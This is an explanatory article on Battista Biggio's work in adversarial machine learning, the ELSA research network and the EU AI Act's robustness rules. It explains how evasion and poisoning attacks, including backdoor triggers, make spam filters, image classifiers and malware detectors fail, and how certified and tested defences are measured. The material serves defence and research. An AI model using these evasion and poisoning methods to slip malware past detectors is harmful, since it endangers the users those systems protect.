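# Battista Biggio on security as a foundation for trustworthy AI

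## Who is Battista Biggio, and why does he tie trust in AI to security?

Battista Biggio is a computer scientist at the University of Cagliari, in Sardinia. He helped found adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can deliberately make machine-learning systems fail and how to stop them. These systems learn rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer. A spam filter, for example, learns from messages that people have already sorted into wanted and unwanted. Biggio works on AI security, the protection of AI systems against deliberate attack. In public talks and in a 2023 presentation to Italy's Chamber of Deputies, he has tied it to the larger question of whether anyone can yet trust AI where failure does real damage.

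Biggio earned his doctorate at Cagliari in 2010 and became a full professor there in 2024. On his website, he writes that he was attacking machine-learning models "well before adversarial examples were even discovered". An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong.

He also has a commercial interest in the subject. In 2015 he co-founded Pluribus One, a spin-off of his laboratory, and he still manages its research and development. The company sells AI-based products for business and cybersecurity, including protection for web services and endpoint devices, according to *AI Security and Safety*, a description of the lab that Biggio wrote with Demontis, Pintor and colleagues. In 2022 he joined the advisory council of Bosch AI Shield, which defends models against theft. These ties matter for his judgements about how urgent the problem is, but they don't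 make his technical results less sound, since other researchers can repeat them.

### From spam filters to gradient attacks

Biggio came to AI security through the problem of spam. In the mid-2000s, spammers began hiding their text inside images, where filters could not read it. His colleagues at Cagliari built a plug-in that extracted the text, and it worked for a while. Then spammers distorted the lettering so that people could still read it but software could not, and the lab built a detector for the distortions. Malware detection followed the same pattern. In both fields, the people producing the data react to the classifier, which is the program that sorts the data.

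Biggio's two best-known papers described this contest mathematically. In 2012, with Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov, he published a poisoning attack, which tampers with training data so that the resulting model makes errors. Ten years later the paper won the Test of Time Award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2013 he and seven co-authors published an evasion attack, which alters the inputs to a trained model without changing the model itself.

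The 2013 paper grew out of a result by Nedim Šrndić and Laskov, according to *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2017 history of the field. Šrndić and Laskov had built a detector for malicious PDF files and tried to fool it. When the detector used a nonlinear model, one whose score is not a simple weighted sum, their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious files. They guessed that the nonlinearity itself gave protection. Biggio's group suspected that the attack failed because it was suited to linear models, and asked what an attack designed for a nonlinear model would do. Their attack followed the gradient, the list of numbers giving how fast the model's score changes as each input feature changes. Training uses gradients to adjust a model until it fits the data, but an attacker can keep the model fixed and adjust the input instead. "It's fighting machine learning with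 machine learning," Biggio told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, in 2021.

The attack worked against nonlinear models, including neural networks. Šrndić and Laskov, who helped write the 2013 paper, later used it to defeat PDF detectors of the kind they had thought robust. At about the same time, Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google independently found the same weakness in deep neural networks, the large layered models behind modern image recognition. They had been trying to understand what the networks learn, and found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network label a picture of a school bus as an ostrich.

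### What it means for a prediction to be robust

An invented spam filter shows the main ideas. The filter gives each word a score, adds the scores, and blocks any message whose total is above 0. "Offer" scores +2 and "prize" +1.5, so a message with both totals 3.5 and is blocked. The spammer then adds two harmless words, "meeting" and "report", which score −2 each because they are common in office mail. The total falls to −0.5 and the message passes, though its readers still see the offer and the prize. In his lecture course *Machine Learning Security*, Biggio (2021) teaches this kind of attack, called evasion, with nearly the same example, built on the real filter SpamAssassin.

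Whether this filter counts as robust depends on what the spammer may do. A threat model is a stated assumption about what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Here the spammer wants the message delivered, knows the scores, and can add words but not delete any. If the limit is one extra word, and no word scores below −2, the best the spammer can reach is 1.5, and the filter still blocks the message. With two words it fails. In symbols, let f be the filter, x the message and y the correct label. The prediction is robust if

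f(x + d) = y for every allowed change d,

where the threat model settles which changes are allowed. Robustness in this sense concerns hostile inputs. The word also covers inputs that merely differ from the training data, such as snow for a car that has only seen sun.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right under every allowed change. Suppose the invented filter sorts 95 of 100 test messages correctly, but two well-chosen words would make it missort 60 of those 95. Its accuracy is 95%, and its robust accuracy is 35%.

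For a filter that adds up word scores, anyone can compute the second figure exactly. For a large neural network, nobody can try every change, according to slides from Biggio's current laboratory, sAIferLab (2025). Testers therefore run an attack: they state the attacker's aim as an optimisation problem and use an algorithm to search for a solution. The usual algorithm takes a small step along the gradient, moves the result back within the allowed limits if necessary, and repeats. An attack-based test gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better search might find more failures. The alternative is certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change within stated limits alters the output, but it is available only in limited cases.

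Poisoning attacks the same filter through its training data. If the spammer can get enough junk mail containing "meeting" into that data, the filter will learn a positive score for the word and start blocking real invitations. Finding the most damaging examples takes a lot of computation, because the attacker has to work out how the model would turn out after training on each candidate set. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey that Biggio co-wrote, separates attacks that degrade a model generally from attacks that aim at particular inputs. It also describes backdoors, where the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker planted, such as a sticker on a stop sign.

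### What Biggio claims

In *AI Security*, a presentation at a security conference of the European standards body ETSI in October 2022, Biggio (2022) called AI successful in many applications but "extremely fragile" against adversarial examples. In *Hacking AI*, a TEDx talk the following year, he asked a general audience: "We Should Build Trustworthy Machines, … But Can We?" His answer was "Not yet". The same month, in *Trustworthy AI*, Biggio (2023) told the Chamber of Deputies that after more than ten years of research, "we only know how to design robust/secure AI models under ...", which do not suit real applications.

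The link between security and trust is clearest in a project he coordinated from 2022 to 2024. The University of Cagliari's *TrustML project* page lists adversarial robustness first among three challenges holding back trustworthy AI, and states that the limitations of current models "prevent their applicability in security-sensitive and safety-critical domains".

Biggio does not call security a precondition of trust in any of these statements, though they can naturally be read that way. If fragility under attack is a reason not to use AI in a hospital or a malware scanner, then such a system must withstand attack before people can rely on it. Tallam (2025) goes further in *Security‑First AI*, arguing explicitly that security must come first, as a "foundational layer" beneath safety, transparency and alignment. Biggio's own wording supports a more modest claim, that security is necessary in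 certain uses and nobody yet knows how to provide it there.

### The argument from the worst case

Developers normally judge a model by testing it on data held back from training and counting the errors. In his lectures, Biggio points out that this practice assumes the source of the data does not depend on the classifier and any noise in the data is random. When both assumptions hold, the error rate on the held-back data is a fair estimate of the average error rate in use.

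An attacker breaks both assumptions. Spammers write their messages with the filter in mind and add the noise most likely to cause a mistake. Biggio compares this with two classic models of a noisy telephone line. Claude Shannon treated errors as random, which makes a large number at once improbable. Richard Hamming assumed an opponent who can corrupt any symbols, up to a fixed number. A code that handles typical errors under Shannon's model can fail every time under Hamming's.

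Ordinary accuracy therefore sets only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because an attacker can always choose to change nothing. The invented filter, with its ordinary accuracy of 95%, could have a robust accuracy of 90% or zero. Ordinary accuracy can also mislead someone choosing between two models. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength, and they show how the more accurate model under normal conditions may become the less accurate one as attacks get stronger.

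So a good test score gives no assurance that a system will work when someone gains from making it fail. Engineers in other fields already reason this way. For example, they judge a lock by how well it resists someone trying to open it.

Biggio's own teaching points out some limits to this conclusion. He tells students that the adversary "is not omnipotent", since spam must stay readable and malware must still run, and that studying an all-powerful attacker reveals little about realistic ones. He defends testing against attackers who know everything about the model because it shows the worst case, and he expects systems that survive it to withstand weaker attackers too. The argument also doesn't require the model to provide all the protection. Access controls, a second sensor or a human check can make an attack harder even when the model remains fragile. But Biggio sees no measure of how much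 protection the model adds to these layers. Encryption comes with theoretical estimates of how long it can resist attack, which he told Communications of the ACM is "very far from what we have in the AI field."

### One requirement among seven

Trustworthy AI is the term that an expert group set up by the European Commission chose for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The group spelled it out in seven requirements:

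- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- environmental and societal well-being
- accountability

Biggio does not dispute the list, even though the resistance to attack he emphasizes is only part of its second item. In his slides for the Chamber of Deputies, he names explainability, fairness and privacy under the title "It's Not Just AI Robustness/Security…". On another slide, he adds that these have "similar issues" and need more research. His TrustML project also covered explainability and uncertainty estimation alongside robustness.

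Security can be indispensable even as one of seven requirements, especially since several of the others can also fail under attack. An attacker can use carefully chosen queries to learn whether a person's record was in a model's training data, which breaches that person's privacy. Tampered training data can introduce bias. Explanations are vulnerable too. Hava Siegelmann, who started a programme on deceiving AI at the US defence research agency DARPA, told Communications of the ACM that explainable AI "is the easiest thing to trick". Showing that a model is fair or private on ordinary data therefore doesn't show that it will remain so under attack.

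Security is not the base of everything else just because other requirements depend on it. A recruitment model that rejects qualified women no matter how anyone alters their applications is robust but unfair. A secure system can also be one that nobody can hold to account. The reply supports the claim that security is necessary where attackers have a motive, but not the idea that security comes first and the other six follow.

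### What robustness costs

Suppose the owner of the invented filter lowers the threshold from 0 to −1 to stop the two-word trick. The filter now blocks the doctored message, which scores −0.5, but it also blocks a genuine email about a job "offer" and a "meeting", which scores 0. The spammer can still get through by adding one more harmless word.

Real defences face the same difficulty. Biggio and Roli report an experiment on a humanoid robot's vision system in which the classifier rejected any image too far from its training examples. The defence helped only against small alterations, and it caused some extra mistakes when nobody was attacking.

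ELSA, the European research network on secure and safe AI to which Biggio's lab belongs, treats such costs as general. Its research agenda, *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023), warns that demanding more robustness or privacy will in most cases reduce how well a system does its main job. It adds that robustness can conflict with fairness, citing work by Xu and colleagues on adversarial training, a defence in which a model learns from attacked examples. Privacy can conflict with transparency and fairness. A later chapter, however, calls the theoretical relations among these properties "still unclear". Apostol Vassilev is firmer in slides for the US standards institute NIST, where he says that no system can do its best on every attribute at once and that organisations have to set priorities for each use.

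These conflicts are a serious problem for anyone who wants as much robustness as possible in every system. They are less of a problem for Biggio's position, because how much robustness a system needs depends on its threat model. A film recommender that few people would bother to attack should probably keep its accuracy. A malware scanner's accuracy is of little use if it disappears when malware authors try to evade detection. The choice is harder for systems between these extremes. A hospital may have to accept more wrong diagnoses on ordinary days in return for protection against an attack that may never come, and it can't settle that choice with a theorem. Fairness makes the choice harder still, since the people who get worse results because of a defence may not be the people it protects.

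### How often attacks happen

The worst-case argument is persuasive only where someone is trying to cause the failure. The examples under the heading "Attacks against AI are Pervasive!" in Biggio's ETSI slides are researchers' demonstrations: glasses that fool face recognition, doctored road signs, audio with a hidden command, and altered Windows malware. They show that many kinds of model are vulnerable, but not that criminals are exploiting those vulnerabilities.

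Biggio helped to collect better evidence as a co-author of *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning and appeared in a journal the following year. The questionnaire had 32 questions and was anonymous and unpaid. The researchers recruited first among their own contacts and then by direct message in online communities for practitioners. The respondents' organisations came from at least 26 countries, and the most common sectors were healthcare and IT security.

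Twenty-four respondents (17.3%) said they had seen someone circumvent an AI system at work. The researchers read the descriptions and found that most were of something else or too vague to classify.

| What the 24 respondents described | Number |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Ordinary security incidents, such as botnets | 4 |
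| Too unclear to classify | 9 |

Only five people, 3.6% of the sample, described attacks on machine learning, and some of their reports were doubtful. Two of the evasion cases were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents themselves doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. One poisoning report was vague. The other two attacks did not require computing a model's gradients. Job seekers gamed a recruitment system, and workers who feared that automation would replace them stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

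In line with this, about half of the practitioners thought an attack in the next twelve months unlikely or very unlikely, and 17.2% thought it likely or very likely. Those who dismissed poisoning or evasion mostly said that outsiders could not reach their data, that the attack did not fit their use, or that nobody would bother. But people at IT security firms, who deal with attackers as part of their work, rated evasion as significantly more relevant than the rest of the sample did, which fits Biggio's argument.

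The survey does not show how common attacks are in general. The respondents were volunteers, and one of the communities the researchers approached was built around a toolkit for adversarial robustness, which may have attracted people already alert to attacks. On the other hand, respondents may have missed attacks, because fewer than a third reported any knowledge of adversarial machine learning and a successful evasion looks like an ordinary mistake. One respondent, answering a different question, described users testing comments to learn what would trigger an abuse filter and sharing the results with others. The researchers did not count that among the five.

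Later work has added cases without settling the rate. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), which Biggio also co-authored, combines earlier reports with new ones in a database of 32 AI security incidents. Many resulted from neglect of established security and privacy practices. Cinà and colleagues list public examples of poisoning, including a group of extremists mislabelling pictures to corrupt Google's image search, and users teaching Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive remarks within hours of its release in 2016. Biggio is more cautious about Tay in a lecture slide titled "A Deliberate Poisoning Attack?"

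Although attacks are rare, Biggio and Roli urge designers to simulate them before release, because a defence built only in response to past attacks cannot stop a new one. The history of spam supports this view, since spammers changed tactics whenever a filter began to cost them money. The same may happen in other fields as more money and power come to depend on automated decisions, but incident data do not yet confirm that forecast. It is probably sensible for many firms today to put ordinary security first and test against adversarial examples only in systems that someone has a clear reason to attack.

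Better numbers would require better incident reporting. In *Position*, Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) observed that regulators were going to require the collection of AI safety incidents, but nobody had proposed doing the same for security incidents, so they drafted a scheme for it. In November 2025 Kathrin Grosse, the survey's first author and a former postdoctoral researcher with Biggio, was still presenting incident reporting as a proposal, at a NOVA LINCS seminar in Portugal. Until companies report such incidents routinely, a low count could mean either that attacks are rare or that few people notice them.

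## How far have Biggio and the ELSA network got in building and testing robust AI?

In 2023, Biggio told Italian deputies that researchers could secure AI only under simplified scenarios. He was already working on the problem with the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), a network that started in September 2022 with 26 founding members. Mario Fritz of CISPA, a German research centre for information security in Saarbrücken, coordinated it, as Engel (2025) reports in *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026*. The University of Cagliari's *ELSA Project* page gives the budget as about €7.4 million and lists Biggio as principal investigator.

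Biggio was also one of five editors of ELSA's 2023 research agenda. He and his Cagliari colleagues Ambra Demontis, Angelo Sotgiu and Maura Pintor led the writing of the report on technical robustness that the agenda draws on. The agenda's passages on robustness probably reflect his views closely, though ELSA published them collectively.

The European Commission first funded ELSA until August 2025, then added a year. By June 2025 researchers had acknowledged ELSA's support in more than 220 papers, according to Engel, and the network had given twelve small companies €60,000 each. Another 15 members joined that autumn, according to AImageLab's *ELSA Network Expansion* (2025). ELLIS's *Final ELSA General Assembly* page listed the last meeting for May 2026 in Saarbrücken, and the funding period ended that August. No single project replaces ELSA. Angelov's *ELSA*, a set of slides prepared before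 the final meeting, listed a follow-on project called ELLIOT, on large models that handle several kinds of data, and three further proposals that were under review, in negotiation or in preparation.

The methods themselves and what happened when people tried them are the better evidence of whether AI has become harder to attack. Counts of papers and grants don't show this. *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, ELSA's account of its work up to February 2024, published in the EU's research database, CORDIS, doesn't show it either. It mentions more reliable tests and more efficient certification but gives no measurements.

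### Threat model first, then guarantees, then tests

ELSA asks developers in its agenda to begin with a formal threat model that covers the defender's abilities as well as the attacker's. Without one, researchers patch each weakness as it appears, attackers find another, and any promise of trustworthiness lasts only until the next attack. Researchers who start from a formal threat model can sometimes prove that a whole class of attacks will fail.

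ELSA therefore prefers formal guarantees where possible. Where a guarantee would reduce performance too much, the next best option is extensive testing, although no number of tests can cover every traffic situation a self-driving car will meet. For systems without guarantees, ELSA recommends the usual safety engineering measures, such as redundant sensors, monitoring and a plan for quick recovery.

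Developers today often have to choose between formal guarantees and testing, and the agenda acknowledges that both have serious weaknesses. Methods that give guarantees often do not scale to large networks, and most cover only changes within a simple mathematical distance of the original input. Tests work on larger models but tend to overestimate their robustness.

ELSA also proposes a way to make this work part of companies' daily routine. Many firms already manage machine learning through a cycle called MLOps, in which they prepare data, train a model, then package, validate, deploy and monitor it. The standard cycle includes no security or privacy testing. ELSA's version, MLTrustOps, starts from the threat model and the legal and ethical requirements, and adds three activities.

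The invented spam filter from the previous section can illustrate them. For trustworthy training, its developers would check the training messages for tampering and train the filter to handle added harmless words. For trustworthy testing, they would first attack the filter alone, as programmers test a single unit of code, and then the whole mail system, where a check on the sender might stop a message the filter had let through. For trustworthy monitoring, they would watch for signs of evasion after release, such as a run of blocked-word messages that score just under the threshold, and respond quickly.

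MLTrustOps is a proposal, and ELSA says more research is needed before anyone can automate the testing. The cycle also depends on rigorous testing. If the developers' attacks on their own filter are too weak, they will release a fragile filter and believe it is safe.

### When a weak attack makes a defence look strong

Researchers have made this mistake repeatedly. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), including Biggio, studied why in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, a partly ELSA-funded paper that appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2022. They note that even after experts published guidelines for testing defences, other researchers found that the robustness of 13 new defences had been overestimated.

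The search behind an attack-based test aims to reduce a number called the loss, which is low when the model gives the wrong answer that the attacker wants. If the search ends without finding an input that fools the model, the tester counts the prediction as robust. But the search may have ended for reasons that have nothing to do with the strength of the model. Pintor and colleagues identify six:

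- Part of the defence gives no usable gradient, so the search has no direction to follow.
- The gradient is so noisy or random that following it does not reduce the loss.
- The software finds a successful input and then throws it away.
- The search stops too early or takes steps of the wrong size.
- The attacker searches on a simplified copy of the model, and the result does not fool the real one.
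- The search gets stuck in a flat region where no small step helps.

An ordinary programming fault caused the discarded successes. An attack might fool the model at step 40 but end at step 100 on an input that the model gets right. Software that returns only the last input would then report a failure. The researchers found this fault in versions of a standard attack in the four most widely used Python libraries for running such attacks.

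For each failure they designed an indicator that a computer can check. To detect a search that stopped too early, the program records the lowest loss found so far at every step and calculates

D = (fall in the lowest loss over the last 10 steps) / (fall over the whole search).

If D is 1% or more, the search was still making progress when it ended. For example, if the lowest loss fell from 5.0 to 2.0 overall and from 2.3 to 2.0 in the last ten steps, D is 0.3/3.0, or 10%, so the tester should run the attack for longer.

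Another indicator is whether the attack succeeds when there is no limit on how much it may change the input. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so an input that changes the model's answer certainly exists. If the attack still cannot find one, it is not working properly.

The researchers applied the indicators to seven published defences for image classifiers, repaired the attacks, and remeasured each defence's robust accuracy on 100 test images.

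| Defence | Main faults in the original test | Robust accuracy before | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unusable gradients | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners Take All | Noisy gradients, discarded successes | 67% | 9% |
| Input transformations | Random gradients, discarded successes | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Search stopped after 10 steps | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Search stopped early and got stuck | 77% | 1% |
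| JPEG compression | Attack aimed at a copy without the compression | 74% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | Search stopped early and got stuck | 75% | 3% |

Sotgiu, who co-wrote the paper, also developed Deep Neural Rejection, so the group was testing its own work too. The table does not show how common such errors are, because the researchers chose most of these defences knowing that their original tests were wrong. They wanted to see whether the indicators would have caught the errors. The indicators did, and they flagged nothing for two models whose tests were sound. One was an undefended network with a robust accuracy of 0%. The other had gone through adversarial training and kept 48%, which is a real gain but still leaves about half the images open to attack.

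Stronger ready-made attacks did not reliably solve the problem. One version of a popular automated attack still measured 99% robust accuracy for defensive distillation, and another measured 68% for "Turning a Weakness into a Strength". The group then examined six more recent models from leading venues. The attack without limits failed on every model for at least two of the ten images tried. The models' measured robust accuracies of 47% to 90% may therefore be too high, though the researchers did not work out by how much.

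Biggio's group later turned from defences to attacks. *AttackBench* (2024), which he co-wrote, compares more than 100 attack implementations in over 800 configurations on two standard image datasets. Only a few outperformed the rest, and bugs kept many from finding better solutions or from running at all. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little unless the tester also reports the attack, software and settings used.

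This is solid progress on measurement, since developers can now catch several kinds of false result that experts used to find by hand. But Pintor and colleagues caution that a test with no warnings does not show that a model is robust, because the indicators detect only known faults. Nobody has yet automated the skilled work of adapting an attack to an unusual defence.

### What a guarantee covers

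A certified defence avoids this uncertainty by proving that no attack of a stated kind can succeed. Gibert, Le and colleagues, including Biggio, built one for detecting Windows malware in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024), which was partly funded by ELSA. Malware authors can often evade a detector by filling unused space in a program or adding content to it, without changing what the program does.

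The defence limits how much any one addition can influence the result. It cuts the file into chunks of, say, 512 bytes, and a neural network classifies each chunk separately as "malware" or "benign". The majority label is the result, and a tie counts as malware.

Suppose a malicious file has 100 chunks, with 70 votes for "malware" and 30 for "benign". In the worst case, each chunk the attacker alters changes a malware vote to a benign one. After 20 alterations the count is 50 to 50, and a tie counts as malware. After 21 it is 49 to 51, and the file passes as benign. The file is therefore still classified as malware after any attack that alters up to 20 chunks.

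In symbols, let m be the number of malware votes, b the number of benign votes, and k the number of chunks the attacker can alter. The verdict is safe if

m ≥ b + 2k.

The 2 is there because each altered chunk removes a vote from one side and adds one to the other. If the attacker can only insert new chunks, the original votes do not change and the condition is m ≥ b + k. The example file would then still be detected after 40 new benign chunks were inserted. This requires the detector to first pad each section of the file to a whole number of chunks, so that an insertion does not shift the rest of the content across chunk boundaries.

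With 512-byte chunks, the example file is 51,200 bytes long, and the guarantee covers any single continuous alteration of up to 9,728 bytes, or 19% of the file. This limit allows for an alteration that starts in the middle of a chunk and so affects one more chunk than its length would suggest.

On real files, the guarantee came at a modest cost. With a network called MalConv and 512-byte chunks, ordinary accuracy fell from 97.0% to 96.1%. Certified accuracy, the share of files that the detector gets right with a guarantee, depended on how much of the file the attacker could alter:

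| Share of the file altered in one block | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 93.5% |
| 20% | 88.2% |
| 40% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 0% |

The researchers also attacked 500 malicious files with a combination of known techniques. The ordinary MalConv detector caught only 33.0% of the altered files, while the chunk-based version caught 85.2% and had a guarantee for 81.6%. The attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy and the proof gives a lower bound, so the true value for changes of that size is between 81.6% and 85.2%. The benefit was smaller for another network, MalConvGCT. Its ordinary version caught 81.0% of the altered files, and the chunk-based version caught 83.0%, with a guarantee for only 69.6%.

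The guarantee leaves out a good deal. An attacker can outvote the original chunks by inserting as much benign content as the file already holds, which Gibert and colleagues identify as a key vulnerability. Needing that much content may not be much of an obstacle, since doubling a file's size is easy. The number of chunks affected also matters more than the number of bytes, so changing one byte in each of 21 chunks would already exceed the limit in the example. Re-encrypting or rewriting the whole program alters every chunk. The proof shows only that an attack will not change the verdict, so a detector that already misses a new kind of malware will go on missing it.

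The result is still useful, because an attacker has to do much more to evade this detector than the ordinary ones in the study, which sometimes failed after an attacker added a few thousand bytes. The result is also a good example of ELSA's method, because the threat model is explicit enough for a user to see which attacks remain possible.

### The Android malware competition

ELSA also tested other people's defences. At SaTML, a 2025 conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, four Cagliari researchers including Biggio ran a contest for programs that detect malicious Android apps. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues explain in *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition* that small alterations can fool such detectors, and that the detectors get worse over time as apps change.

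The contest had three tracks. In one, the attacker knew which features of an app the detector used and could change up to 100 of them directly in the data. In another, the attacker knew neither the model nor its features and had to alter real apps without breaking them. The remaining track had no attacker and measured how detectors' performance changed over time on apps from 2020 to 2022. All entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. In the two attack tracks, a detector could wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless apps, so entrants could not catch malware simply by blocking almost everything.

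The winner was DeepTrust, which Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) describe in a paper of the same name. Gibert had also led the work on the certified Windows detector. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists the share of malware that each detector caught in the track with real altered apps (*Malware Detection on ELSA-RAMD Track 2*).

| Detector | Malware caught, no attack | Malware caught under attack |
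|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 77.3% | 3.8% |
| SVM-CB | 75.4% | 4.9% |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 11.7% |
| C-PCT | 59.2% | 35.8% |
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 77.7% |

DREBIN is a well-known detector from 2014 that adds up weighted features, much like the invented spam filter. Sec-SVM, an earlier defence by Demontis, Biggio and others, spreads the weight more evenly across features, so an attacker has to change more of them. It caught three times as much altered malware as DREBIN but still missed almost nine samples in ten.

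DeepTrust's result looks like a breakthrough, since the attack hardly affected it. The system passes each app through a sequence of neural networks. The first has strong adversarial training, and if it classifies an app as malicious with high confidence, that decision stands. Otherwise, a second network, trained differently, checks the app together with an anomaly detector. If neither raises an alarm, the decision returns to the first network. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues argue that this works because an attacker cannot tell which network produced the answer, and so cannot easily improve the attack step by step.

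That explanation is also a reason for caution, because several of the defences that Pintor and colleagues re-examined had seemed strong because they disrupted the attacker's search, and they failed once someone adapted the attack to them. The contest used a standard attack on all entrants, and in this track the attacker knew nothing about the model. The 77.7% is therefore an upper bound, and an attack designed for this sequence of networks might lower it. Some of the robustness is probably real, because adversarial training alone improved detection substantially in the team's experiments. Even without an attack, though, DeepTrust missed more than a fifth of the malware.

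ELSA also hoped to learn whether making a detector robust to attackers would help it cope with the natural change in apps over the years, so that a single defence could address both problems. Coping with that change remains an unsolved problem. *McNdroid* (2026), a newer benchmark for Android malware, tests a range of detectors on apps from later periods than their training data and finds that they perform substantially worse. Combining several kinds of information about each app helped in the later years but did not remove the decline. Companies therefore still have to retrain their detectors regularly on newly collected apps, and each new collection gives attackers another opportunity to poison the data.

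## What does Biggio say about the EU's robustness requirements, and can they be met?

In November 2023, EU governments and the European Parliament were still negotiating the AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to how much harm they could cause. Biggio's slides for Italy's Chamber of Deputies listed some uses that the draft treated as high-risk, including biometric identification, employment and law enforcement. He wrote "How?" on the next slide, which was about the requirements for such systems.

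He told the deputies that the Act demands trustworthy models, but that developing them is "still an open research problem". He said this is because mathematical guarantees are hard to obtain and work only in limited cases, and because researchers have trouble even defining a reliable test. The faulty tests that Pintor and colleagues repaired illustrate the difficulty with testing.

Biggio did not advise waiting for the research. He recommended that developers work through a checklist of risks for each application, from collecting the data to checking the model's output. He also named some tools that developers lacked:

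- a way to record how they built a model, including how they collected and labelled the data, how they trained and evaluated the model, and which protections they added
- software that tests models automatically under different application settings
- protocols for systematic red-teaming, in which people attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses

He also called for more research and education, and for an initiative to help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI while complying with the law.

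In his TEDx talk the same month, "The Perils of Regulating AI", Biggio made nearly the same points. ELSA's research agenda, which he had co-edited that summer, has a very different tone. It describes the EU's plan to regulate AI as an "opportunity to unite behind common goals" that would give the field certainty and direction.

The agenda's position and Biggio's are closer than they sound. The agenda calls the Act's requirements "clear and essential", but it also expresses doubt that even the best available defences make AI secure in real applications. Biggio asked for help in meeting the requirements, not for weaker ones. He saw a risk that the law would require something nobody can yet build, regulate the technology instead of its uses, and hold back open-source development.

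### What Article 15 requires

The EU adopted the Act in 2024. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) explains that before a company can sell a high-risk system, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, and give the system the CE mark. For most of the uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, the company does this assessment itself.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) divides the article into eight requirements, six of them about risks specific to AI.

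The Act uses "robustness" more narrowly than Biggio does. Under that word, Article 15 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, as well as feedback loops, in which a system keeps learning from its own biased output. Deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity, where the article names five problems:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with ready-made components that developers use in training
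- adversarial examples, or model evasion
- confidentiality attacks, which extract secrets such as training data
- model flaws

Companies must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks. Biggio's 2012 and 2013 papers deal with data poisoning and evasion, so the law covers the attacks he has studied for most of his career.

An invented example shows what the duty could involve. A company uses a tool to rank CVs, and some applicants hide extra keywords in white text that a recruiter cannot see. The company could prevent the trick by making the tool read only visible text, and detect attempts by comparing the visible text with the full file. It could respond by passing suspicious CVs to a recruiter, and resolve the problem by ranking the affected applications again. It could control the damage by never letting the score alone decide who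 gets an interview.

None of these measures changes the model. Article 15 is about how the whole system behaves when someone interferes with it, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes when contrasting it with rules that protect a model from theft. The duty is therefore easier to meet than Biggio's remarks about models might suggest.

### What counts as an appropriate level

Article 15 doesn't specify how many doctored CVs the tool must rank correctly. It leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

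Suppose two companies sell such tools. Alfa tests its tool with keyword stuffing and reports a robust accuracy of 90%. Beta pays specialists to search for the most damaging wording and reports 40%. Beta may still have the better tool, because Alfa's attack was weak. Without an agreed test, customers and regulators can't compare the two tools.

Biggio pointed to this gap. ELSA's agenda also noted that regulations would require procedures for assessing robustness, but that it was "still unclear how this should be practically implemented". Two years later, *Lost in Vagueness* still found the definition of robustness and the provisions on it "insufficiently specified".

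In the meantime, *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) suggests that assessors check compliance by finding out whether a company has tested its system under extreme loads, monitors changes in the incoming data, and has deliberately caused faults to see how the system copes. These checks would expose a careless company, but they mostly establish that a company ran a test, and even a company acting in good faith can run a weak one.

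Defenders of the Act can reply that Biggio set the bar too high, since the law requires an appropriate level of protection, not perfection. The text supports them. Recital 74, as described in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), ties the level to the system's purpose and to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". An early draft, quoted in *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022), required high-risk systems to be "resilient" to errors and faults, but the adopted Act softens this to "as resilient as possible". ELSA itself accepts that absolute security is often unattainable and that developers should protect against the threats that matter, which it considers compatible with laws that require appropriate protection.

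The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks the Act demands the impossible. A company that analyses its risks, uses the best defences available, tests them and documents the results has probably met Article 15. But because the duty is tied to the state of the art, it is only as strict as current defences allow. A hospital that buys a compliant system knows that the supplier took reasonable care, but not whether the system would withstand a determined attacker.

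The Act can also be read more strictly, to mean that some high-risk systems cannot lawfully go on sale until researchers work out how to make them comply. ELSA's agenda is closer to this reading, since it calls meeting the Act's security and safety requirements a challenge that researchers must solve "to allow the usage" of AI in high-risk applications. The duties do not apply yet, so companies don't know which reading regulators and courts will choose.

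### The standards are late

Technical standards should supply the missing detail. If a company follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, the law presumes that it complies with the matching requirement. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

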